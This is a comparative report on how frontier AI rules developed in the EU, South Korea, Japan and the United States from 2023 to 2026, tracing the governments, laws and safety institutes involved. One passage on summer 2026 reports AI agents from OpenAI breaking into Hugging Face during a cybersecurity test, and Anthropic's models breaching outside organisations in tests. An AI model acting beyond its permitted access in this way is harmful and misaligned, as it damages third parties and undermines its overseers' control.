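| Penalties | None at first, possibly some after repeated breaches | Fines, starting a year after the duties |

France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted. Companies can follow a code that industry helped to write, and the documentation duty resembles the model cards the three countries had proposed. The year without fines is also similar to their proposed observation period, although it ended on a fixed date whether or not anyone had broken the rules. The 10^25 threshold was probably above the computation used to train any Mistral or Aleph Alpha model by then, so the strictest duties would apply first to American companies, which may have made the deal easier to accept.

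Macron complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. The member states nevertheless approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, after Gabriel Attal had replaced Borne as prime minister. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed several members of the European Parliament, as Mistral's supporters had told them that light rules would give Europe an independent rival to the American companies. Both Mistral and Aleph Alpha later signed the code of practice.

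### Germany from Scholz to Merz

Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the Free Democrats lost all their seats in the February 2025 election. Friedrich Merz of the CDU became chancellor in May. He created a digital ministry and appointed Karsten Wildberger, a former retail executive and CDU member, to lead it.

That summer, wallstreet-online's *Bundesregierung will europäische KI-Regulierung verschieben* reported, citing unnamed government sources in the newspaper Handelsblatt, that Merz's government would press the EU for a moratorium on implementing the Act. One senior official said that companies still lacked specific instructions, above all the code of practice. The code was for general-purpose models, so this objection directly concerned the frontier rules. But the Commission refused a pause and published the code in July, and the duties took effect on time in August.

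Merz then broadened his criticism. At a Franco-German digital summit in Berlin in November 2025, he called for less regulation and more private investment. Wildberger said there that regulation in its current form was preventing innovation, Henrich reported in *Merz bei Digitalgipfel*. After a meeting of EU leaders in March 2026, Merz promised a review of the whole rulebook, according to wallstreet-online's *Merz will KI-Verordnung komplett auf den Prüfstand stellen* (2026). He said the leaders had given the Commission a general mandate for another AI omnibus, a law that amends several others at once.

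Wildberger, Merz's minister, took a position similar to that of Wissing, who served under Merz's predecessor. In spring 2026 Wildberger objected to regulating AI during development, before there was any product, but he insisted that a company must make sure a product is safe before selling it. Presse Augsburg's *Wildberger fordert mehr "Gestaltungsfreiheit" bei KI* also reports that he defended the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms. His distinction between development and sale leaves more room for frontier rules than Wissing's distinction between technology and applications, because a general-purpose model can itself be the product on sale.

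The change of ruling party therefore seems to have affected how much of the Act Germany wanted to reopen more than its reasons for wanting to. Scholz's government resisted one chapter of the draft but then voted for the final Act, while Merz's government wanted a review of the entire law soon after it took effect. Their reasons may have been similar partly because the Social Democrats sat in both cabinets, although neither Wissing nor Wildberger belonged to that party.

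### France's prime ministers and its president

In France, the shifts in policy did not follow the changes of prime minister. Borne was in office when France opposed the rules, and Attal when it voted for them. In January 2025, under François Bayrou, France set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It is a partnership of existing public bodies with no legal form of its own. Days later Macron told the Paris summit, "We will simplify", and said that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", as reported in Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*.

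By November 2025 Sébastien Lecornu was prime minister, and Macron was still calling for simpler regulation. *Macron calls for 'massive' acceleration of AI adoption in France, Europe* (2025) reported that he also wanted stronger protection of the European market against American and Chinese technology companies. At the Berlin summit Macron wanted a digital tax and rules favouring European companies, while Merz was wary of so much state intervention. On the AI rules, Macron spoke of making existing laws clearer and simpler, but Merz wanted fewer of them. Macron's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, stressed that digital policy had to preserve European values.

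Three months later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Macron said that "Europe is not blindly focused on regulation" but was also "a safe space", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Macron Tells AI Summit He's Determined to Shape Rules With Allies*. In 2023 he had complained that the Act would drive innovation elsewhere, but he now presented it as part of Europe's appeal. By then Michel Barnier and Bayrou had both lost office over budgets, and AI played no part in either fall.

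### Italy's own AI law

Meloni's government has added a national law to the EU rules. It introduced the bill in spring 2024, and the Senate gave it final approval on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55. Law 132 of 2025 took effect the following month. It gives supervision of AI to two government agencies, one for digital services and one for cybersecurity. It leaves final decisions in court cases to judges and in medical care to doctors. Children under 14 need their parents' consent to use AI, and anyone who spreads harmful deepfakes can go to prison for one to five years. The government also announced up to €1 billion of public investment in AI, cybersecurity and related companies.

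The Italian law changes almost nothing for frontier AI. By its own terms, it creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond the EU's. Italy has thus become stricter about how people use AI while leaving the regulation of developers to the EU, consistent with its position in 2023. This division also reflects EU law, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and stricter Italian rules for the same models might well have conflicted with them.

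The Senate vote shows that AI policy can divide parties. The opposition could vote against the whole package, including its funding and institutional arrangements, without objecting to the protection of children or to penalties for deepfakes. The vote is weak evidence of Italian parties' views on frontier models, since senators were not voting on them.

### The Digital Omnibus

The campaign to loosen the Act produced a law in 2026. EU leaders "strongly pushed the simplification agenda" in October 2025, according to *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23 October 2025* (Drachenberg, Papunen and Vieira Ferreira, 2025). The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November, the day after the Berlin summit. The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. About 120 civil society organisations had already signed an open letter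 against the plan, which they saw as weakening digital rights.

Governments broadly favoured simplification. After a leaders' retreat in February 2026, the president of the European Council reported "unanimous agreement" to continue with it (Costa, 2026, *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*). Macron, Merz and Meloni were part of that agreement, but it concerned simplification in general and doesn't show what each of them wanted for AI. In the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, the presidency described the measure as essential to Europe's digital sovereignty. Germany made the most far-reaching public demands of the three governments. France supported simpler rules but resisted simply having fewer of them.

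The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing, which would otherwise have begun six days later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. From December 2026, the law also bans AI that creates sexualised deepfakes.

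The Omnibus did not change the main frontier provisions. The European Commission's consolidated text of the Act labels the passages the Omnibus added or amended, and *Article 51*, which defines the upper tier, has no such label. The Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models also took effect on schedule in August.

Article 51 contains a simpler way to loosen the rules. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a procedure in which Parliament and the governments can object but do not negotiate a new law. The threshold is already under review, and there are reasonable technical grounds for changing it, since training runs have grown and computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But a much higher threshold would release some companies from the safety duties, with far less public argument than the Omnibus attracted.

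### Positions after the incidents of summer 2026

Events in 2026 changed the debate by giving Europeans reason to worry both about losing access to American models and about what those models might do. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took the models offline to comply. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations in tests.

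The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about the incidents (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). However, the Act exempts testing and developing a model before its release, so a company could argue that an accident during testing falls outside it.

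In Germany, Merz's government opened a national AI safety institute, AISI Deutschland, at the end of August. Wildberger, who had warned in spring against regulating development, then proposed an international authority for the most powerful models, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted common safety standards, prescribed tests and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and he wanted both the United States and China to take part. In *Braucht KI eine internationale Aufsichtsbehörde?*, Hahn interviewed the law professor Philipp Hacker, who doubted that such a body could have direct power over companies and said that binding regulation remained a matter for states or the EU. In late September Wildberger also demanded more safety from AI companies, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026).

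He kept to the growth agenda despite his concern about safety. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* (2026), he said at the government's digital summit in early November that he took the risks seriously, but that the greatest risk was being too slow and making no decisions. A government taskforce presented its plan there to make Germany an "AI nation" by 2030. Its targets, reported in dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf*, include AI use by at least 80% of large companies and three times as many AI start-ups.

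Macron moved further, urging democracies at the G7 summit in June to cooperate on regulating advanced AI. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). In November he gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call for AI security, in which developers promise to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their advanced models, help independent experts evaluate them and build in ways of shutting them down. The evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as misuse. The French presidency's list of attending heads of state and government, given in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), includes those of the UK, Canada and Japan but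 not Merz or Meloni.

The Paris Call has much in common with the three-country paper. Companies describe their own models, outsiders examine them, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the official communiqué set no timetable or system of sanctions. Macron asked for more elsewhere. He told Les Echos that France would promote European regulation and that companies would accept a check on their models before children could use them, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He also said that AI should undergo audits and certification before release, roughly as toys do, according to Focus' *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*. Compulsory certification of all models would go well beyond the AI Act, which France had thought too strict three years earlier.

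Macron cannot stand in the 2027 presidential election, so France will soon have its first new president since the AI Act. Some of his opponents on the left have already taken positions on AI. According to Таралеж's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, leader of the radical-left France Unbowed, backed Macron's proposal for an international body to stop a few companies or states controlling the most powerful models. The Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, wanted a French public body to test AI systems before they reach the market. The National Rally may matter more than either because it could win the presidency.

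EU leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. António Costa, the president of the European Council, argued there that Europe could help shape international standards because of its experience with the AI Act, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Much of the meeting was about funding European models. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported an official estimate that technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion in investment.

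### Industrial interest or a law that is hard to undo

One explanation for this record is that national industrial interests persist when governing parties change. This fits the joint paper well, since a Green minister, a Free Democrat, Macron's centrists and Meloni's right-wing coalition all supported the same text. It also fits the Omnibus. High-risk duties affect thousands of European companies that use AI or sell products containing it, whereas the strictest frontier duties affect a handful of developers, most of them American. Governments acting for their own industries would be expected to delay the high-risk duties and tolerate the frontier duties, as they did.

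Industrial interest is a weaker explanation if it means protecting national model-makers. Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build the largest language models in 2024, but Germany's support for looser rules grew afterwards. *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* (The Decoder, 2026) summarises a report by a government advisory commission, which counted only nine notable models from Germany between 2023 and 2025, against 250 from the United States. Large users of AI probably matter more to Berlin than model-makers do. In December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister brought together eight European companies, including BMW, SAP, Siemens and Mistral, to develop industrial AI and reduce dependence on foreign technology (Boursorama, 2026, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*). But if industrial interest can explain both light rules for Mistral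 in 2023 and tighter controls on frontier models in 2026, it can explain almost any policy.

The alternative explanation is that an EU regulation is hard for a new government to undo. Germany's failed attempt at a moratorium in 2025 supports this. Merz had just won an election and led the EU's largest economy, but he couldn't stop the frontier duties from taking effect.

However, the Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, so EU legislation can change quite fast when most governments want it to. They chose to delay the high-risk duties and leave the definition of the upper tier as it was. The difficulty of amending EU law explains why one dissatisfied government could not weaken the frontier rules, but not why a group of governments didn't try harder. The likelier reason is that the rules cost European companies little. After the summer of 2026, governments also had safety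 reasons to keep them.

The law protects the text of the Act much better than its enforcement. By autumn 2026 the Commission had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, ZDFheute reported, but proceedings usually last months or years. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which tests the most important models, had waited months for access because of the American export restrictions. One EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. The AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit said that the responsible unit needed far more staff and technical expertise. Voss, the Christian Democrat who had opposed the joint paper in 2023, joined Social Democratic, Green and liberal colleagues in calling for a further law on liability for damage caused by AI. At the time, the chancellor, also a Christian Democrat, was still promising to review the Act.

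## Party politics behind the AI laws of South Korea and Japan, 2024 to 2026

South Korea and Japan passed AI framework laws five months apart, when neither government could pass a bill without opposition support. In both countries the parties agreed on a law that required little of companies, and South Korea's next government further softened the effect of the Korean law.

### Nineteen bills in Seoul

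South Korean lawmakers had introduced AI bills since July 2020, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). All of them lapsed when the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, ended its term in May 2024. The Democratic Party held a majority in the new Assembly, while President Yoon Suk Yeol belonged to the conservative People Power Party. Yoon could veto the Democrats' bills and they could vote down his, so an AI law needed support from both sides.

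The two parties began with different priorities. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reported that the People Power Party put industrial promotion first, while the Democrats paid more attention to safety rules. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute, told the hearing that parliament should set minimal standards and refine them later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor, wanted the law to contain only the most basic principles, with separate rules for each sector. Choi Min-hee, the Democrat who chaired the science committee, urged members to combine their bills.

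The bills followed this party division less closely. In October 2024 four civic groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, compared 11 of them in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, a joint opinion on the legislation. Only one, from the Democrat Kwon Chil-seung, would have banned any type of AI, and it left the government to decide which types. Almost none of the bills set penalties for breaching the duties they imposed on risky AI. The only two that provided for an AI safety institute came from the People Power Party.

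A Democratic bill by Kim Woo-young was the only one to define general-purpose models, and it would have required developers of the riskiest ones to report their safety evaluations to the government. But it also contained the principle "permit first, regulate later", which civic groups strongly opposed. A People Power Party bill contained the same principle. The groups concluded that most of the bills leaned towards promoting industry, regardless of party.

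The science committee merged 19 bills, of which five came from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two from both sides, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The two parties' policy chiefs reached agreement on 13 November, and a subcommittee passed the merged text eight days later, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The full committee approved it unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

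A week later, on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached him on 14 December. It nevertheless passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The next day it impeached Han Duck-soo, the prime minister then standing in for Yoon.

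The parties had settled the main text before the crisis began, so the crisis did not produce the agreement. The vote shows that the deal could survive an extreme breakdown in relations between them. It probably helped that the law required neither party to give up much.

### How the parties settled their disputes

| Dispute | Positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Banned types of AI | One Democratic bill and the civic groups wanted bans; industry feared excessive regulation | No bans |
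| Risky uses | Democrats stressed duties on companies; the People Power Party stressed support for industry | Both, with much of the detail left to a government decree |
| Penalties | Civic groups wanted penalties for breaking the main duties | Fines of up to 30 million won for a few breaches |
| Investigations | A People Power Party member opposed the ministry's new power | The power stayed |
| Military AI | A Democrat wanted the law to cover it | Exempt, with a separate law possible later |
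| Copyright | The culture ministry wanted companies to disclose training data | Left out |

The Act requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, be able to explain its results, protect users and keep people in charge of it, but it bans nothing. High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in fields that the law lists. But according to Shin & Kim, a company that uses such a system need only make an effort to assess the system's effect on basic rights. The civic groups had wanted to make that assessment compulsory.

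Members of the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee reopened some disputes on 17 December. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that the Democrat Kim Yong-min objected to the exemption for defence and national security. He asked whether the state could use exempt AI to track lawmakers, as he said it had during the "recent insurrection". Yoo Sang-im, the science minister, replied that a separate law could deal with military AI. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained that the ministry's power to investigate companies was not in the original bills.

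Copyright caused less trouble than it had in Britain. A culture ministry official asked for a clause on training data, but Kim Hyun, a Democratic member, called it unacceptable. Yoo told the committee that Han had settled the matter that morning. Unlike Labour's ministers, the Koreans kept copyright out of their bill, which passed nine days later.

This method made agreement easier but only postponed many disputes. One industry official told Asia Business Daily, in *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, that the Act met little disagreement because it contained "only basic content". The official expected companies to object if later policies became regulation.

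### Duties on the largest models

Article 32 of the Act contains the rules closest to frontier AI safety. A company whose AI exceeds a set scale must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. It must also monitor the system and send the results to the science minister. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, who can submit these results for them, so the law can in principle apply to American developers.

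The Act left the computation threshold to an enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules under the law. In its September 2025 draft, the science ministry set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, predicted in the opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that very few models would ever meet it. A high threshold may be reasonable if the government is interested only in the most capable models, but it also lets Korea have a frontier safety rule at no cost to most Korean companies.

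The penalties are much weaker than Europe's. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry cannot fine a developer directly for failing to assess its risks. According to Shin & Kim, the minister would first have to investigate and order the company to stop or correct the breach, and could fine it only for ignoring the order. For a company able to spend billions on a model, disobeying would mainly harm its reputation and its relations with the Korean government.

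### The law under President Lee

Lee Jae-myung led the Democratic Party when it agreed to the Act. He became president in June 2025, and his party still had a majority in the Assembly. The party had stressed safety rules in opposition and could now strengthen the law without its rival's consent.

The ministry's September draft kept the list of high-impact uses as short as the Act allowed. The ministry also promised a grace period during which companies would have to obey the law but would not be fined. Min, one of the draft's harshest critics, pointed out that the government had renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee. He took this as evidence that the government cared more about growth than oversight.

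Industry was already pressing for delay before Lee's election. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, companies asked for two to three years without regulatory enforcement (Asia Business Daily, *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*). The following month, 65 experts organised to amend the Act, objecting in part to vague terms such as "high-impact AI" (Asia Business Daily, *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*). Choi Kyung-jin, who had argued for a minimal law at the 2024 hearing, led one of their subcommittees.

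At least one lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029 (Seungmin Helen Lee, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The government instead announced in November 2025 that the grace period would last at least a year, but let the Act take effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. President Lee had signed the enforcement decree the day before (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). The European Union, by contrast, postponed the duties themselves under its high-risk rules.

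A pause in fines can be a sensible way to introduce a complicated law. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they weren't ready to comply, and small companies have few lawyers. The case for a pause is weaker for the largest developers, which are best able to prepare. The government could have given small companies more time and enforced Article 32 from the first day.

Civic groups objected that the grace period removed what little accountability the Act contained. South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would create loopholes. Seungmin Helen Lee, a cyber risk analyst, gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. The AI Basic Act could require a label on such an image but would not protect the person in it, although other Korean laws punish people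 who make sexual deepfakes.

On 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, the Assembly approved an amendment merged from nine bills, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The amendment wrote the committee's new name into law. It also covered preparations for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and gave more support to AI companies and to public bodies that use AI, according to Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025). Bae Kyung-hoon, who had asked for minimal standards at the 2024 hearing and was by now Lee's science minister, praised government and parliament for working together on the amendment, DigitalToday reported.

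The remaining amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, a week after the government approved a revised decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing on the draft, describes a new system for deciding which AI products public bodies should consider first when buying. The draft also widened the definition of people who have difficulty using AI to include job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the capital region. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the final version also provided support for AI start-ups. These changes mostly affect who benefits from AI and did not resolve the disputes over penalties and bans.

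President Lee's wider programme has the same emphasis. The strategy committee aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to its February 2026 action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*. The plan covers 12 fields, including computing infrastructure, home-grown models, regulatory reform and defence. None of the 12 is named for safety, although one concerns a "basic society" in which everyone shares the benefits of AI. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026) finds that Lee's science policy changes direction from Yoon's and centres on AI, basic research and training researchers.

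### The Korean safety institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. The Act passed a month later and gave it a legal basis. Article 12 of the amended text still provides for an AI Safety Institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). A Korean minister would need a vote in the Assembly to remove that basis, unlike a minister in Britain.

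From the start, the institute presented itself as a help to industry. In Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the institute's first director said it was not a regulator and that he wanted to keep safety rules from hindering companies. The newspaper also reported a staff shortage, which it linked to the institute's position inside ETRI.

ETRI still listed the institute under its original name in spring 2026. That May, the institute published its fourth AI Safety Forecast Report, based on three months of news coverage. The report ranked governance as the central theme and discussed ways to monitor AI agents over long periods. Such work can help officials prepare, but it doesn't require access to unreleased models. The British institute is unusual in having that access. The Korean institute has a firmer legal footing than the British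 one but has shown less evidence that it can test the newest systems.

### Japan's law without penalties

Fumio Kishida's government set up Japan's AI Safety Institute inside an existing public agency for information technology in February 2024, without a statute and before the country had an AI law. Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida as leader of the Liberal Democratic Party and as prime minister that October. He called an election in which the party and its coalition partner, Komeito, lost their lower-house majority. The AI bill that his cabinet sent to parliament in February 2025 therefore needed opposition votes to pass.

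The Constitutional Democrats, Japan's largest opposition party, voted with the coalition for the AI bill, and the upper house gave it final approval on 28 May 2025. The Communist Party voted against the bill, apparently because it wanted stronger protection against harm.

The Cabinet Office's outline of the act gives two reasons for the law: Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about the technology. The government responded to the first with a headquarters led by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers, and a basic plan for research, computing facilities and skills. It responded to the second with lighter measures, under which officials would write guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI had infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with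 these policies, but the law contains no fines for those that refuse.

For actual harm, the government relied on the criminal code and the laws of each sector. This is defensible for fraud or a faulty medical device, which those laws already cover, but it gives officials much less basis to act when a frontier model has a dangerous capability and has not yet hurt anyone. Japan has no equivalent of Article 32, so developers can decide whether to assess such a model and whom to tell. Even the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy had left room for sanctions.

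The clearest sign of concern about advanced AI is in a resolution that the lower house's Cabinet Committee attached to the bill on 24 April 2025. Parliament uses such resolutions to tell the government how it would like a law to be applied, but they aren't binding. The committee asked for research on aligning AI with human ethics, values and aims. It also asked for stricter action against deepfake pornography, especially involving children, and for better public education about the risks.

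Other parts of the resolution supported the government's economic aims. The committee told ministers to weigh the benefits of wider AI use as well as minimise its risks. It also wanted domestic services based on large Japanese-language models, since most of the generative AI used in Japan came from abroad. A party that cared mainly about safety could point to the request to minimise risks, and one that cared mainly about industry could point to the request for domestic services. Neither had to vote for a new duty on companies.

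Japan continued to implement the law after its prime minister changed. Ishiba's government set up the headquarters in September 2025, in his last weeks in office. Sanae Takaichi, also a Liberal Democrat, replaced him in October, after Komeito left the coalition and the Japan Innovation Party agreed to support her instead. Her cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December. Her government also promised to enlarge the safety institute, using the British institute as a model for its size and doubling the staff as a first step.

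This is modest evidence of continuity, since Takaichi inherited a law that her own party had written and that set few limits on her. Her promise to the institute is more informative, because she could have adopted a growth plan without it. Like Labour in Britain, she was willing to give a testing body more resources while leaving companies free to decide how far to cooperate.

### Explanations for the agreement

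Committee work partly explains why the parties in South Korea agreed. Members merged bills from both parties, and a Democratic chair had reason to seek a text that a conservative president would sign. But the previous Assembly had also discussed AI legislation and failed to pass any. In Japan the cabinet drafted the bill, and the committee's most visible contribution was a nonbinding resolution. Cross-party drafting therefore can't explain agreement in both countries.

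A shared industrial aim fits both cases better. Korean and Japanese politicians feared falling behind the United States and China and wanted national AI companies. Yang Seung-yeop, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), describes the Korean Act as combining Europe's concern for basic rights with America's concern for industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. Seungmin Helen Lee reports that Korean lawmakers boast that 80% to 90% of the Act promotes AI rather than restricting it.

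That aim doesn't settle how much regulation to accept, and the Korean Act has critics on both sides. In a 2025 report on the Act's structure for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar praise its industrial policy but warn that its regulatory part could undermine the rest. They argue that compute thresholds and reporting duties add paperwork without making companies more accountable. The civic groups wanted more duties, backed by penalties. If parliament had tried to satisfy either side fully, it might well have lost the near-unanimous vote.

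The parties seem to have agreed mainly because the obligations are weak. In Korea they dropped bans, kept fines very low and deferred the hardest questions, and in Japan the government proposed no fines. Both laws resemble valence issues because lawmakers left out most of the provisions that could have made them positional. Article 32 of the Korean law is an exception, but it applies to only a few very large developers and its enforcement is weak.

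Weak obligations are only a limited explanation, because they make a law easy to pass but don't oblige a new government to keep it. Lee's government could have delayed the entire Act, as some wanted, or replaced Article 32 with voluntary guidance. It did neither. South Korea has a presidential system and went through the bitterest transfer of power among the countries compared here, which suggests that neither presidential government nor party hostility is enough to explain the American reversal. The government hasn't yet fined anyone, however. The minimum grace period ends in January 2027, and the government will then have to choose between extending it and enforcing the law against companies it has promised to help.

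## The United States from Biden to Trump, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Korean parties, Joe Biden never secured a statute for his frontier AI policy. He relied on an executive order, which Donald Trump cancelled on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. But the federal institute that tests frontier models survived, and in June 2026 Trump signed his own frontier AI order, which revived some of the same work.

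### Biden's order and its legal basis

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It gave agencies across the federal government tasks on subjects from civil rights to cyber security. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies use AI in decisions about government benefits, and to a rule on discrimination by AI systems in health programmes.

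Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security or public health. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations of training computation, the level South Korea later chose, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The order did not give officials the power to delay a model's release.

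Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on existing laws. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that he took his authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. For another part of the order, he used emergency powers against foreign cyber-attacks. His message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, described new duties to keep records on foreigners who use American cloud services, including to train large models.

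Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Biden's defenders could reply that Congress had not acted and that model developers were not going to wait for it. But a later president could also end such a policy without Congress.

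The order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety, working closely with its British counterpart. The agreements were voluntary, so under Biden the law required companies to share test results but not their models.

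### The promise to repeal and the revocation

In its election platform, adopted on 8 July 2024, the Republican National Committee promised to repeal what it called Biden's "dangerous" order. The committee said, as quoted by TIME, that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and that Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage did not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. Republicans were attacking the order's civil-rights provisions and its burden on business, but the order also contained the frontier reporting duties, so repeal would end those too.

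Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI put the two parties on opposite sides of the issue, at least on paper, even if few Americans based their vote on it. No large British party had promised anything similar in 2024.

Trump kept the promise with Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed another order directing officials to find and review every policy that had followed from Biden's AI order. Fortune (2025) quotes the second order's demand for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

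The revocation ended the compulsory reporting system, which had only begun to run. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### The institute under three names

The revocation did not close the institute, because the order had never mentioned it by name. No statute protected it, so the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have shut it down, but he renamed it instead.

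| Layer | Under Biden | Under Trump, by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | The same body, renamed in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Money and access | Up to $10 million in 2024; voluntary agreements with two companies | About $10 million a year; voluntary agreements with five companies |
| Legal powers | Developers had to report safety tests | No duty to report; voluntary early access to models |
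| Stated purpose | The science of AI safety and the risks of advanced AI | National security, help for industry and competition with China |

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department criticized "censorship and regulations" that it said had been imposed under the guise of national security, and promised to free innovators from such standards. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had left that February, while Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair of the British institute.

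Some advocates of regulation welcomed the new centre. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the centre's focus on model evaluation and security showed that the administration understood the connection between innovation and security. He wanted Congress to give it enough resources and authority. The group added that NIST had begun evaluating and monitoring frontier AI under the first Trump administration. This gives that administration too much credit, since the testing institute dates from 2023, but it offered Republicans a way to treat the work as their own.

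The American institute still receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, 2026). Congress provided a similar sum in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the gap with Britain is not mainly his doing. The British institute was already better funded when Labour took office, and Labour then increased its funding.

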